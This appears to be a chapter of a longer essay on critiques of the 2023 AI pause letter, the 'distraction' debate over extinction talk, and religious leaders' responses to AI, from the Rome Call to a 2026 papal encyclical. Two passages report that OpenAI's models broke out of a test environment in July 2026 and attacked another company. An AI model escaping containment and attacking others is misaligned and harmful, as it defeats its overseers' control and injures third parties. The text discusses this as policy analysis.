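Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, answered FLI on the day the letter became news. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed that misinformation, effects on workers and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they argued that FLI had chosen a speculative version of each risk and ignored a version of each that was already hurting people.

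| FLI's worry | The harm they thought more pressing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines flood the world with propaganda | People rely on wrong answers | The news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool |
| Machines take all the jobs | Companies gain power over workers | Workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
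| Humanity loses control of civilisation | Attackers exploit chatbots connected to other software | Users had made almost every chatbot leak confidential details |

A pause on new models would do nothing about present harms, because the systems causing them were already on the market. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that FLI was wrong to treat AI like nuclear weapons. Language models were far cheaper to build, the know-how had spread, and a model comparable to GPT-3 could run on a 2020 MacBook. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant.

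Kapoor and Narayanan were right that nobody could recall a model already running on people's laptops. Their claim that larger models had stopped being the main source of new abilities has held up less well, since AI companies went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing clusters and got much more capable systems. Their warning about security has held up best. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, which was both the sort of security failure that Kapoor and Narayanan had wanted people to study and the sort of loss of control that safety researchers had feared.

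### Three claims in one objection

Critics of the letter often made three claims together: that the fear of extinction is unfounded, that talking about it draws attention from present harms, and that such talk flatters the companies. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a warning about an asteroid could reduce news coverage of a famine or leave it unchanged, whether or not the warning was correct, and in each case it would benefit a company that sold asteroid defences.

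In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called loss of control and human obsolescence "valid long-term concerns" but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

Critics who called the danger unfounded mostly argued their case in the press. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that developed it systematically. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, one of the more careful popular versions, holds that as forecasts reach further ahead, the unknowns multiply so fast that planning around them is impractical. Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster, because there are no past cases to calibrate an estimate against.

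The lack of past cases is a good reason to distrust a precise percentage, but it does not make the danger small. A politician who does not want to regulate can nearly always ask for more evidence, and that demand can be used against ethicists too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) sets Narayanan and Kapoor's argument beside that of Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, who opposed rules on AI discrimination because there "hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Ethicists had documented such discrimination for years by then.

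There is good evidence that the letter flattered the companies. FLI wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing only OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Kapoor and Narayanan called this "criti-hype", or criticism that repeats a company's boasts. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blamed longtermists for the race. Torres argued that longtermists had promoted AI as humanity's saviour, persuaded billionaires to fund it, and were now alarmed at how fast it was moving.

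But a flattering description can be accurate. By 2026 Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code, so FLI's claim about general tasks looks much more plausible now than when Kapoor and Narayanan criticised it. Whether companies also used the alarm to shape regulation in their favour is a separate question.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Before the letter, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. After the letter, this became the critics' main complaint. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according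 to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial.

Few people who raised this objection offered evidence for it. Noema's essayists at least described a mechanism, saying that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. But attention to one danger of a technology can also increase attention to its other dangers, or reduce attention to subjects unrelated to AI.

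Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then reported how much various risks worried them.

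People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. If extinction talk distracted readers as its critics feared, their worry about immediate harms should have fallen.

A result like this can rule out a large effect more easily than a small one. Suppose that a comparison has 1,000 people in each group. The smallest difference it would detect four times out of five, at the usual standard of significance, is about

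2.8 × √(2/1000) ≈ 0.125 standard deviations.

If people's answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, a drop in concern of less than a quarter of a point could go unnoticed.

The experiments also measured worry, and a participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited grant money. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is different from following months of news coverage. Hoes said cautiously in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The claim is probably untrue of the public's worries, but Myers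 West was talking about regulation and enforcement.

### Searches, grants and government agendas

Google searches are a rough measure of public interest outside the laboratory. After extinction risk became a major news story in spring 2023, searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation, for algorithmic bias by 0.5 and for copyright by 1.3, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. ChatGPT was drawing people to the whole subject at the time, so extinction talk could still have diverted some attention from present harms even as most of these searches rose.

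Allowing for general interest in AI, when searches for existential risk were one standard deviation higher, searches for copyright were about 0.3 lower and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were about 0.3 higher. For most other topics, the association was indistinguishable from zero. Many other factors could affect these figures, and they measure only what people searched for, not what they did.

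Funding is closer to what the critics were worried about, and the ethicists' funding did not collapse. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years, which raised the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Some of these decisions may have been under way before March, and nobody knows what the funders would have given without the extinction debate.

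Governments gave present harms uneven attention. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside larger dangers, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". That same month she had warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers replied that other international and national bodies were already handling present harms. Bletchley is the critics' best example, but a summit's agenda doesn't show that anyone dropped a law or an investigation as a result.

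Campaigners who fear extinction have their own reasons to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection with their own lives. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they had reason to find out which messages work.

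### Rules that serve both concerns

The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of neglect on the same day that Gebru and her co-authors published their reply. Its staff wrote that present and future dangers are "not mutually exclusive challenges" and listed measures against present harms that the institute had backed, including the European Union's AI law and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI.

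Some rules would help with both present harms and extinction risk. Outside auditors can test a model for racial bias and for the ability to help make a weapon. A company that is liable for harm has to pay the person its chatbot defames, and has a reason to hold back a model it cannot control. If developers must disclose their training data, artists can check it for their own work and safety researchers can check it for dangerous material.

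The overlap has limits. A test for bias won't reveal whether a model deceives its developers, so an auditor with a small budget has to choose which to test for. Liability doesn't deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would survive to sue. A rule that applies only to models trained with more compute than GPT-4 would miss the face-recognition programs that lead to wrongful arrests, because those programs need far less. Ethicists could reasonably support FLI's demands for audits and liability but see no use in its pause.

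Several people who work on the ethics of technology signed the letter anyway, including Raja Chatila, a French professor of robotics and AI ethics; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology; and Alan Winfield, the robot ethicist who wanted to reach regulators. Later in 2023, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed a statement against AI harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, as saying that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

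In her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) asked for transparency and rigorous evaluation of data and models. She also wanted developers to practise "foresight", which safety researchers had asked of them for years. FLI has also moved towards the ethicists' subjects. In March 2026 it began working with Florida's state agencies on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps and on training for crisis counsellors.

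## What religious leaders and bodies said

Few religious leaders took a side on the pause. Many wanted the people whom AI affects to help decide its rules, as did the ethicists who rejected the pause letter. The two groups also worried about much the same harms, including discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs.

Religious leaders and bodies responded in four ways, often combining several. Some asked for slower development, and some asked for rules on how people use AI. Others tried to teach believers, engineers or executives to make sound moral judgments about the technology for themselves. Some asked governments and companies to consult them.

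Many clergy first discussed their own work. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) described a growing consensus among them that ChatGPT could write a passable sermon but could not match the passion of real preaching. Hershael York, a dean at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, thought it lacked a soul. These views on how ministers should use a chatbot had no bearing on how fast OpenAI should build the next one.

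### The Rome Call

The Vatican had a text on AI ethics well before ChatGPT. In February 2020, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics*. They accepted six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also supported new forms of regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

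The transparency principle requires AI systems to be explainable "in principle". A company that followed it literally could not have sold a large language model, because nobody could explain such a model's answers. But the Academy provided no inspectors or penalties, and "in principle" can be interpreted loosely. The Rome Call is mostly meant to form the consciences of its signatories, though it also gives some support to regulating how AI is used. It does not call for a slowdown.

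Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the signatories of the Rome Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. *AI Ethics* (2023), a press release from the RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican body that promotes the Call, reports that Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel praised AI as a product of wisdom that God shares with people. He warned that without moral guidance from the Creator, such creativity put humanity in "existential danger". Weisz connected this danger with a threat to the uniqueness and vocation of the human person. Although his phrase resembles the extinction warnings that followed that year, he did not describe a machine that escapes control.

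Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, president of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, stressed in a video message that Islam encourages people to keep increasing their worldly and religious knowledge. He wanted innovation to respect ethical frameworks that preserve human dignity and protect life. A Muslim who agreed with him would not object to fast progress within those frameworks.

The foundation's scientific director, Father Paolo Benanti, had a more technical goal. He wanted a language that could translate moral values into numbers that algorithms can work with, and he called this work "algorethics". It resembles what AI companies call alignment, and it is difficult for the same reason, because developers cannot reliably give a model the values they choose. Pope Francis wrote later that year that nobody can reduce moral judgment to programming. Both men can be right if a machine can follow a moral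 rule without being able to tell when the rule is wrong. Benanti also called humans the true bearers of values.

Francis received the signatories the same day. In his speech, he thanked the organisers for promoting "a shared ethics" and said that nobody should leave the fate of an asylum seeker to an algorithm (Vatican, 2023).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, predicted at the event that AI would "advance even more rapidly in 2023" and said that this called for high ethical standards. Within weeks, Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI. The investment was consistent with the Rome Call, whose six principles don't limit how fast a company can build larger models.

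### Johnnie Moore asks for a pause

On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became news, the Rev. Johnnie Moore called on Twitter for an immediate summit to set limits on AI. Moore is an American evangelical who had served on an advisory board for Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. "I think we ought to pause," he said in an interview quoted in CBN's *'Doomsday Clock' Ticks* (2023).

Moore wanted a slowdown and consultation, which he thought should take place during the pause. He wanted the summit to include people from across the political spectrum, especially religious leaders and ethicists, and people who live "between the coasts", far from California's technology companies. He complained that faith had long been "a blind spot in Silicon Valley". He also said he was not asking anyone to boycott AI, which he expected to improve health and lengthen lives.

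Moore thought America was far enough ahead to pause, but he did not estimate its lead. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 also relied on an American lead. A voluntary halt by American companies would do little to prevent the worst case Moore imagined, in which North Korea invents or steals autonomous weapons. It would at most leave North Korea less to steal, and would not stop it from inventing its own.

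### The Southern Baptists and a handbook for managers

In June 2023 delegates to the annual meeting of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, approved the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They wanted to approach AI with hope, "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". They called on government and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use it with "the utmost care and discernment", and on individual users to be honest and never deceive others for unjust gain or power. They wanted to help shape the technology before it changed their churches, but they did not ask anyone to slow its development.

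They held that people have worth because God made them in his image, whatever they contribute to society, and they expected machines to surpass human ability in some areas. On this view, an AI system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove does not reduce a mathematician's worth. Such a system is harder to reconcile with the view that human dignity rests on superior intelligence.

A former head of the convention's policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), explained in The Christian Post (2023) that the convention's resolutions do not bind individual Baptists but are a serious sign of where the consensus lies. This one passed overwhelmingly. The ERLC (2023) then took it to representatives in Congress, in a letter that mentioned the denomination's 13 million members and urged them to develop AI policies that affirm the God-given dignity of human beings.

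Later that month the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley, published a handbook with the Vatican's department for culture and education. José Roger Flahaux, Brian Patrick Green and Ann Gregg Skeet wrote the handbook, *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies*, for executives who want to make ethics part of everyday management. They start from the principle that a company's actions should serve the common good of humanity and the environment. From this they develop seven guiding principles, including accountability and transparency, and steps for applying them.

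The handbook is meant to shape the consciences of people inside companies before governments have settled on rules. An executive could follow it and still approve a training run of any size.

### Francis on dignity and responsibility

Pope Francis made a much fuller argument in his World Day of Peace message of December 2023. He began by praising science and technology as brilliant products of human intelligence, which he said expresses the dignity people received from their Creator. Progress that brings more order and fellowship to society therefore helps, in his view, to carry out God's plan.

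Cardinal Michael Czerny, who presented the pope's message to reporters, said that AI is acceptable if it serves the common good, protects the value of the human person and promotes fundamental rights, according to Catholic News Service's *AI must serve human potential, not compete against it, pope says* (2023).

Francis based his argument about responsibility on the claim that technology is never neutral. In his view, people's values and interests direct research, and an AI system's effects on society depend on its design, its owners' aims and the situations in which people use it. So for every effect, somebody made a choice and can answer for it. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had reached the same conclusion in March without appealing to religion.

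He wrote that it is not enough to presume that AI's designers will act ethically, and he wanted institutions to examine ethical problems and protect the rights of people who use AI or are affected by it. He feared that as automated decisions spread, it would become harder to tell who was responsible for them, and producers could escape their obligations.

He also made human dignity and fraternity "indisputable criteria" for judging new technologies before they are used. Strict application of this test would delay some products. But the test concerns use, so a company could keep training larger models while waiting for approval to release one.

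The message is most specific about automated decisions on mortgages, jobs, asylum and the likelihood that a convicted person will reoffend. Francis warned, as ethicists had for years, that systematic errors could multiply into real social inequality. He also made a more distinctively religious argument that algorithms must not set aside mercy and forgiveness, or remove a person's chance to change and leave the past behind.

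A program that predicts reoffending uses records of what the prisoner and similar people have done before. Developers might one day answer the usual complaints about it by making it accurate and free of racial bias. Francis would still object because it would judge people by their past.

### What he meant by "technological dictatorship"

The phrase "technological dictatorship" comes from a passage about human limits. Francis argued that people who try to overcome every limit through technology, out of an obsessive wish to control everything, risk losing control over themselves, and that their search for absolute freedom may end in a dictatorship. He blamed a way of thinking that values efficiency above everything and ignores whatever lies outside its immediate interests. He expected this thinking to widen inequality and concentrate knowledge and wealth in a few hands, with grave risks for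 democracy and peace.

In Francis's account, people lose control to other people and to their own desires, whereas the researchers who signed the extinction statement feared losing control to machines. Francis came closest to their worry near the start of the message, where he wrote that technical advances give humanity options, including some that "may pose a risk to our survival". He meant modern technology in general, and he did not return to the point.

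He was more definite about weapons. He thought it imperative that people keep meaningful oversight of autonomous weapons, because such weapons can never be morally responsible for what they do. He also worried that terrorists might acquire them, or that someone might use them to bring down legitimate governments.

### What his treaty would cover

Francis gave the treaty only a few sentences, in which he urged states to adopt a binding agreement that regulates the development and use of AI "in its many forms". Each state would remain responsible for regulating AI at home, while international organisations would help states reach agreements and coordinate their enforcement. He wanted the rules to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wanted the poor and powerless to have a voice in the debate about them.

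If the treaty addressed every concern he raised elsewhere in the message, it would cover automated decisions on loans and asylum, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. That is far broader than the treaty Tolga Bilge's group had proposed six weeks earlier, since a limit on training compute would not stop a program from unfairly rejecting mortgage applicants.

But Francis did not address the subject of Bilge's letter. He set no ceiling on training, no rate of growth and no date, and he did not ask for a pause. Under the treaty he described, a developer could start a training run with ten times GPT-4's compute, but would have to answer for how people used the result. States could add a speed limit to a treaty on AI "development", but Francis did not suggest one. He asked for regulation and tried to form consciences, and his priorities were much closer to Gebru's than to those of the people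 who wanted a pause.

### Hiroshima, and a bishop who wanted to go slowly

Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who led the Pontifical Academy for Life, had planned for leaders of Eastern religions to sign the Rome Call in Japan in July 2023. The event took place a year late, on 9 and 10 July 2024, in Hiroshima, the first city attacked with an atomic bomb. The RenAIssance Foundation counted eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, the Church of England's senior bishop, had signed the call in April 2024.

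The Hiroshima signatories accepted the 2020 principles, which do not specify a pace for AI development. Many religions could agree on the text partly because it is general, like the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Agreeing on details is difficult. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part in a roundtable on AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "religious communities see priorities differently".

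Francis wanted an outright ban on one use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons. He told G7 leaders in June 2024 that they should adopt it, and he repeated to the Hiroshima meeting that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The ban would restrain armies and arms manufacturers but not companies that train chatbots.

Oscar Cantú, the American bishop whose San Jose diocese includes Silicon Valley, spoke about the speed of AI in a May 2024 interview with Religion News Service (2024). The interview took place during a dispute over "Father Justin", a chatbot priest that had imitated the sacrament of confession. Referring to Facebook's old motto about moving fast and breaking things, Cantú said that with AI "we need to move very cautiously and slowly", because the things people would break are human lives and reputations.

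He did not say who should slow down or by how much, and he admitted that he had not studied the subject in depth. His advice to be careful was too general for a government to turn into a rule.

### The evangelicals who wanted to win

Johnnie Moore made a different request in May 2025, when he and the Rev. Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, wrote the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), an open letter to President Trump. About thirty other people have signed it, including the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. "We do not want to see the AI revolution slowing," they wrote. They wanted it to accelerate responsibly and told the president that America had to win the race.

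Moore still wanted to be consulted. The letter's signatories requested an advisory council, including people of faith and ethicists, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They favoured powerful tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

These positions are hard to combine if the race is to build such machines. According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Trump saw it as a contest with China to reach AGI first. The letter is consistent only if winning means having the best tools. In that case, a president who followed it would have to stop American companies from building the machines that several of them openly pursue. The evangelicals rejected a slower pace but asked for a limit. If the technology was close to that limit, the effect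 could have been much the same as that of a slowdown.

Moore did not explain why he had dropped the call for a pause. His 2023 argument relied on a large American lead, which looked smaller after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025. He was also writing to a president who wanted speed. The Future of Life Institute may also have influenced the letter, since Perrigo reported that its representatives shared it with journalists. Five months later the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The letter is therefore weak evidence that evangelicals reached their view of uncontrollable machines independently of AI safety campaigners, although Moore had been alarmed about AI since at least 2023.

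Other American believers focused on the law. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state regulation of AI, which would not have slowed AI development and might have sped it up. The National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith leaders in opposing it, arguing that federal and state governments both have to protect citizens from abuse and harm.

When the idea returned in November, the Word & Wisdom Coalition (2025) asked Congress for regulation, writing that the task was "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos". Its members include the heads of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and of Mormon Women for Ethical Government.

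The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has addressed its own members instead. Its handbook, which The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes, allows AI as a useful aid to learning and teaching but not as a replacement for divine inspiration. Members are to apply this guidance according to conscience, and it does not depend on how fast AI is developed.

### Whether a machine could end the world

These requests reflected different beliefs about how much harm AI could do. The Southern Baptist Convention ended its resolution by confessing that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way", and that no technology can usurp his power. The delegates still warned that AI could have dangerous and dehumanising results, and they did not conclude that AI cannot cause human extinction, as a Baptist might from this confession. Belief that God controls the end of history is also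 compatible with wars and plagues that kill millions, so it gives legislators no reason to ignore a catastrophe on that scale.

In January 2025, the Vatican addressed the fear of extinction more directly than Francis had in 2023, when he mentioned survival in half a sentence. Two of its departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. In a passage about autonomous weapons, *Antiqua et Nova* reported that some AI researchers feared an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity itself, and said this danger demanded serious attention.

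In a warning about idolatry that Perrigo quotes, the same note says AI may be more seductive than the idols of scripture, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI at least gives the illusion of speaking. The Vatican also called AI "a pale reflection of humanity". Someone who fears extinction would dispute that description, since they fear a machine that outthinks people. The warning about idolatry applies either way, because people can worship something weaker than themselves.

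Moore and Rodriguez treated superhuman AI as a real possibility that raises profound theological questions. For Southern Baptists who accept the resolution, part of the answer is that AI cannot take God's place, however capable it becomes.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Cardinals elected Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, after Francis died. He chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, who was pope during the Industrial Revolution and in 1891 published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the rights of workers. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative texts a pope issues and carry more weight than World Day of Peace messages. Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it in person on 25 May, according to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

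Leo went further than Francis on pace, because he wanted politics to be able to slow AI down. Francis had asked states for rules about what developers and users may do, and a government could enforce such rules without being able to control how fast the technology advances.

Leo's position resembles that of the company employees who published "Pacing the Frontier" two months later. They wanted to be able to slow AI to buy time, which is different from deciding to slow it. "Pacing the Frontier" focused on the technology and institutions for checking compliance, while Leo put the responsibility on politics.

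Leo also wrote that AI must be "disarmed". The word covers weapons, but he has used it more broadly. On the evening of his election he wished the world a peace that is "disarmed and disarming", and Santa Clara University's account of the encyclical includes the same phrase. Scholars there read the encyclical as a choice between two biblical cities. Babel represents a future in which a few people hold power and exploit the vulnerable, and a rebuilt Jerusalem represents cooperation and shared dignity. If they are right, disarming AI includes ending the race for it as well as keeping it out of weapons. They add that Leo does not reject AI.

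Anthropic took part in the presentation, as Microsoft and IBM had at the Rome Call signing in 2023. Ten days later, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Gina Christian of OSV News described one Catholic specialist's approval in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*. Amodei had already favoured a slower pace in January, so the timing does not show that Leo persuaded the company. An encyclical about the dangers of AI was also useful to Anthropic, which was asking for rules on all its competitors.

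### The Catholic answer to the calls of September 2026

Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace of AI development in September. Pope Leo had been talking about an "A.I. pause" long before the "recent pandemonium", according to Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026).

In *Experts*, Christian (2026) asked two Catholic specialists about the calls. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company built a chatbot trained on church teaching, thought they were reasonable and overdue. Brian Patrick Green, who co-wrote the 2023 handbook and is now a member of a Vatican working group on AI ethics, argued that others should respect the judgment of the people closest to the technology because they know best what it can do.

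That is a good reason to listen to Amodei, but others close to the technology disagree with him. LeCun and Ng, who knew neural networks as well as anyone in 2023, both rejected a pause. Francis had also warned against relying on designers to behave ethically. His warning is compatible with Green's argument if AI's builders understand its dangers best but still need outside restraint.

Leo was calmer than the company leaders. On 28 September, on the flight home from France, he told journalists that he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, 2026). He said he could still sleep at night but cautioned against dismissing the warnings about what AI might do to humanity (The Dialog, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026).

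After their leaders met with technology firms and AI specialists, the American bishops set up a task force on AI, which they described as a response to Leo's appeal for cooperation, according to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They chose Cantú to lead it. He had told a reporter in 2024 that AI seldom came up in conversations with his parishioners. Later, at the bishops' November meeting in Baltimore, he said that humans must remain in control of AI and that time was running out to establish that oversight (Christian (2026), in *Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop*).

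El Pregonero's *Los seres humanos deben mantener el control sobre la IA* (2026) noted that he spoke after a series of widely reported technical failures. Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'* describes a recorded discussion that he and three other bishops released at the end of the month. If AI is a tool, controlling it depends mainly on the user's conscience, which churches have long experience in forming. But better consciences among users would not have stopped OpenAI's models that July, when they broke out of a test environment without any user telling them to.

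## Is AI a matter for moral and religious leadership?

Bishops, rabbis and imams are free to speak about AI, but it is harder to say whether anyone outside their own congregations should follow them, partly because "leadership" can mean at least five different roles.

| Job | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating moral principles | Good judgement about what matters and why | Saying that no machine should decide to kill |
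| Judging technical facts | Knowledge of AI and of the evidence | Estimating whether a model could escape control |
| Representing a community | Its members' consent, or at least knowledge of their views | Telling Congress what millions of Baptists want |
| Bringing rivals together | Trust on both sides and little stake in the result | Hosting American and Chinese officials |
| Mobilising people | Followers who will act | Getting parishioners to write to their legislators |

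A person can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Geoffrey Hinton understands how language models work but doesn't represent anyone. A pope can draw a large crowd without having that technical knowledge. So even if religious leaders should state principles, it doesn't follow that they should judge the evidence or speak for the public.

### The case for religious leaders

The case for having religious leaders help guide AI development starts from the claim that how fast to build AI, and for what purposes, is partly a question of values. Engineers have no special competence in such questions, and their employers profit more from some answers than from others. Religious thinkers have considered for centuries what a human being is and what people owe one another, and members of their traditions live on both sides of most borders.

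Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist and former speechwriter for President Reagan, was especially blunt about the engineers. In *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, written the week of the pause letter, she called the leaders of Silicon Valley "morally and ethically shallow" and said she had never been clear about what had shaped their consciences. She cited their record, noting that Facebook, for example, knew Instagram was toxic for some teenage girls and changed almost nothing. She wanted a pause of a few years and a "World Congress" to discuss the technology. In April, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Garden of Eden*, she added that these people were brilliant at inventing technology but wrongly thought their brilliance extended to everything else.

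Noonan wanted to "get everyone in" and did not ask the clergy to take over. Her columns support taking the decision away from the companies but leave open who should make it.

David Zvi Kalman, a scholar at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre, said in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a religion that offers moral guidance only on particular matters dooms itself to "ethical obsolescence". Religions may therefore have to address AI to stay relevant, but that gives the rest of the public no reason to listen to them.

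Some believers want religion to have a smaller role. In RealClearReligion's *Religion Should Not Guide Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Jewish writer optimistic about AI argued that religion should adapt to the technology and respond to the ethical problems it raises, but not govern its development.

### Values and technical facts

Suppose a five-year slowdown would lower the chance of human extinction by two percentage points but delay medicines that would have saved ten million lives. Two percent of eight billion people is 160 million, so anyone who simply adds up expected deaths will want the slowdown. Someone else could accept both figures and still oppose the slowdown, because she thinks it wrong to withhold a cure from patients who are certainly dying in order to prevent a harm that may never come. No experiment could settle that disagreement, so the first premise of the case is sound.

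If the slowdown instead lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents eight million expected deaths but causes ten million. The person who adds up deaths now opposes it, although her values haven't changed. These figures are invented, but researchers' estimates of the risk differ by far more than the factor of twenty between the two examples. To get from a moral principle to a policy, a religious leader needs an estimate of the risk, which theology does not supply.

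Religious leaders can rely on experts for the estimate, as legislators do when they vote on vaccines or nuclear power. Some clergy have also learned enough to ask good questions. Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman told the Templeton foundation's interviewers that AI might come to have goals of its own, perhaps destructive ones, which is the worry behind alignment research. But relying on experts works badly when they disagree. In 2023, Hinton and Yann LeCun would have given religious leaders opposite advice.

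A leader can avoid some of this difficulty by saying who should bear the burden of proof. In its report on genetic engineering, *Splicing Life* (1982), a US presidential commission on medical ethics observed that nobody had definitive proof that gene research was dangerous or that it was safe. Whether regulators restricted an experiment had therefore depended on which side had to prove its case. The same is true of AI. Whether developers must show that a system is safe, or critics must show that it is dangerous, is largely a moral choice, and a theologian is as well placed to make it as an engineer.

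### Whether clergy have better judgement

Engineers have no special competence in values, but it doesn't follow that clergy do. Most clergy have at least studied moral reasoning, which few engineering degrees require. But religious institutions have their own interests and a record of moral failures. The founders of the Southern Baptist Convention broke with northern Baptists in 1845 in defence of slaveholders, and Catholic bishops in many countries concealed sexual abuse by priests for decades. If Noonan can cite Instagram as a reason to distrust Mark Zuckerberg's judgement about AI, a critic can cite this history as a reason to distrust the churches. The sensible response is to let neither technologists nor clergy decide alone.

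One reply to Noonan was that markets already limit the power of technology companies. RealClearMarkets' *Contra Peggy Noonan, There Are No Business "Gods"* (2023) points out that Apple went public in 1980 and was close to bankruptcy less than 17 years later. But competition can remove a company without making its successor more careful, and developers of frontier AI also blame competition for their speed.

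The claim that religious thought is long-tested also needs qualification. J. Weekly quotes a 2023 essay by a writer named Spokoiny, who credited Judaism with providing the dominant ethical guide to the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. But people had farmed for thousands of years before Judaism existed, so any guidance it gave came long after the shift began. Religious traditions usually work out their view of a technology after living with it for generations, and someone who fears that AI could do irreversible harm within a decade will doubt that there is time for this.

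Religions also disagree, even within themselves. In 2023 the rabbinical court of the Skverer Hasidim in New York banned its followers from using AI "in every way and form", as part of an existing ban on using the internet without a filter. Kalman, who is also Jewish, wanted his tradition to engage with AI. He predicted in 2023 that religions would ultimately agree on how people ought to relate to it, but his *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say* (2024) argued that Jewish AI ethics was doing something the others were not. Roughly three in ten American adults have no religion.

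Believers can answer that people do not have to share a faith to accept an argument that does not rely on revelation. Atheists can accept Pope Francis's view that a prisoner deserves the chance to change, and many already did. But the more easily outsiders can accept what religious leaders say, the less those leaders add to what philosophers and ethicists were already saying, and they then mainly contribute an audience.

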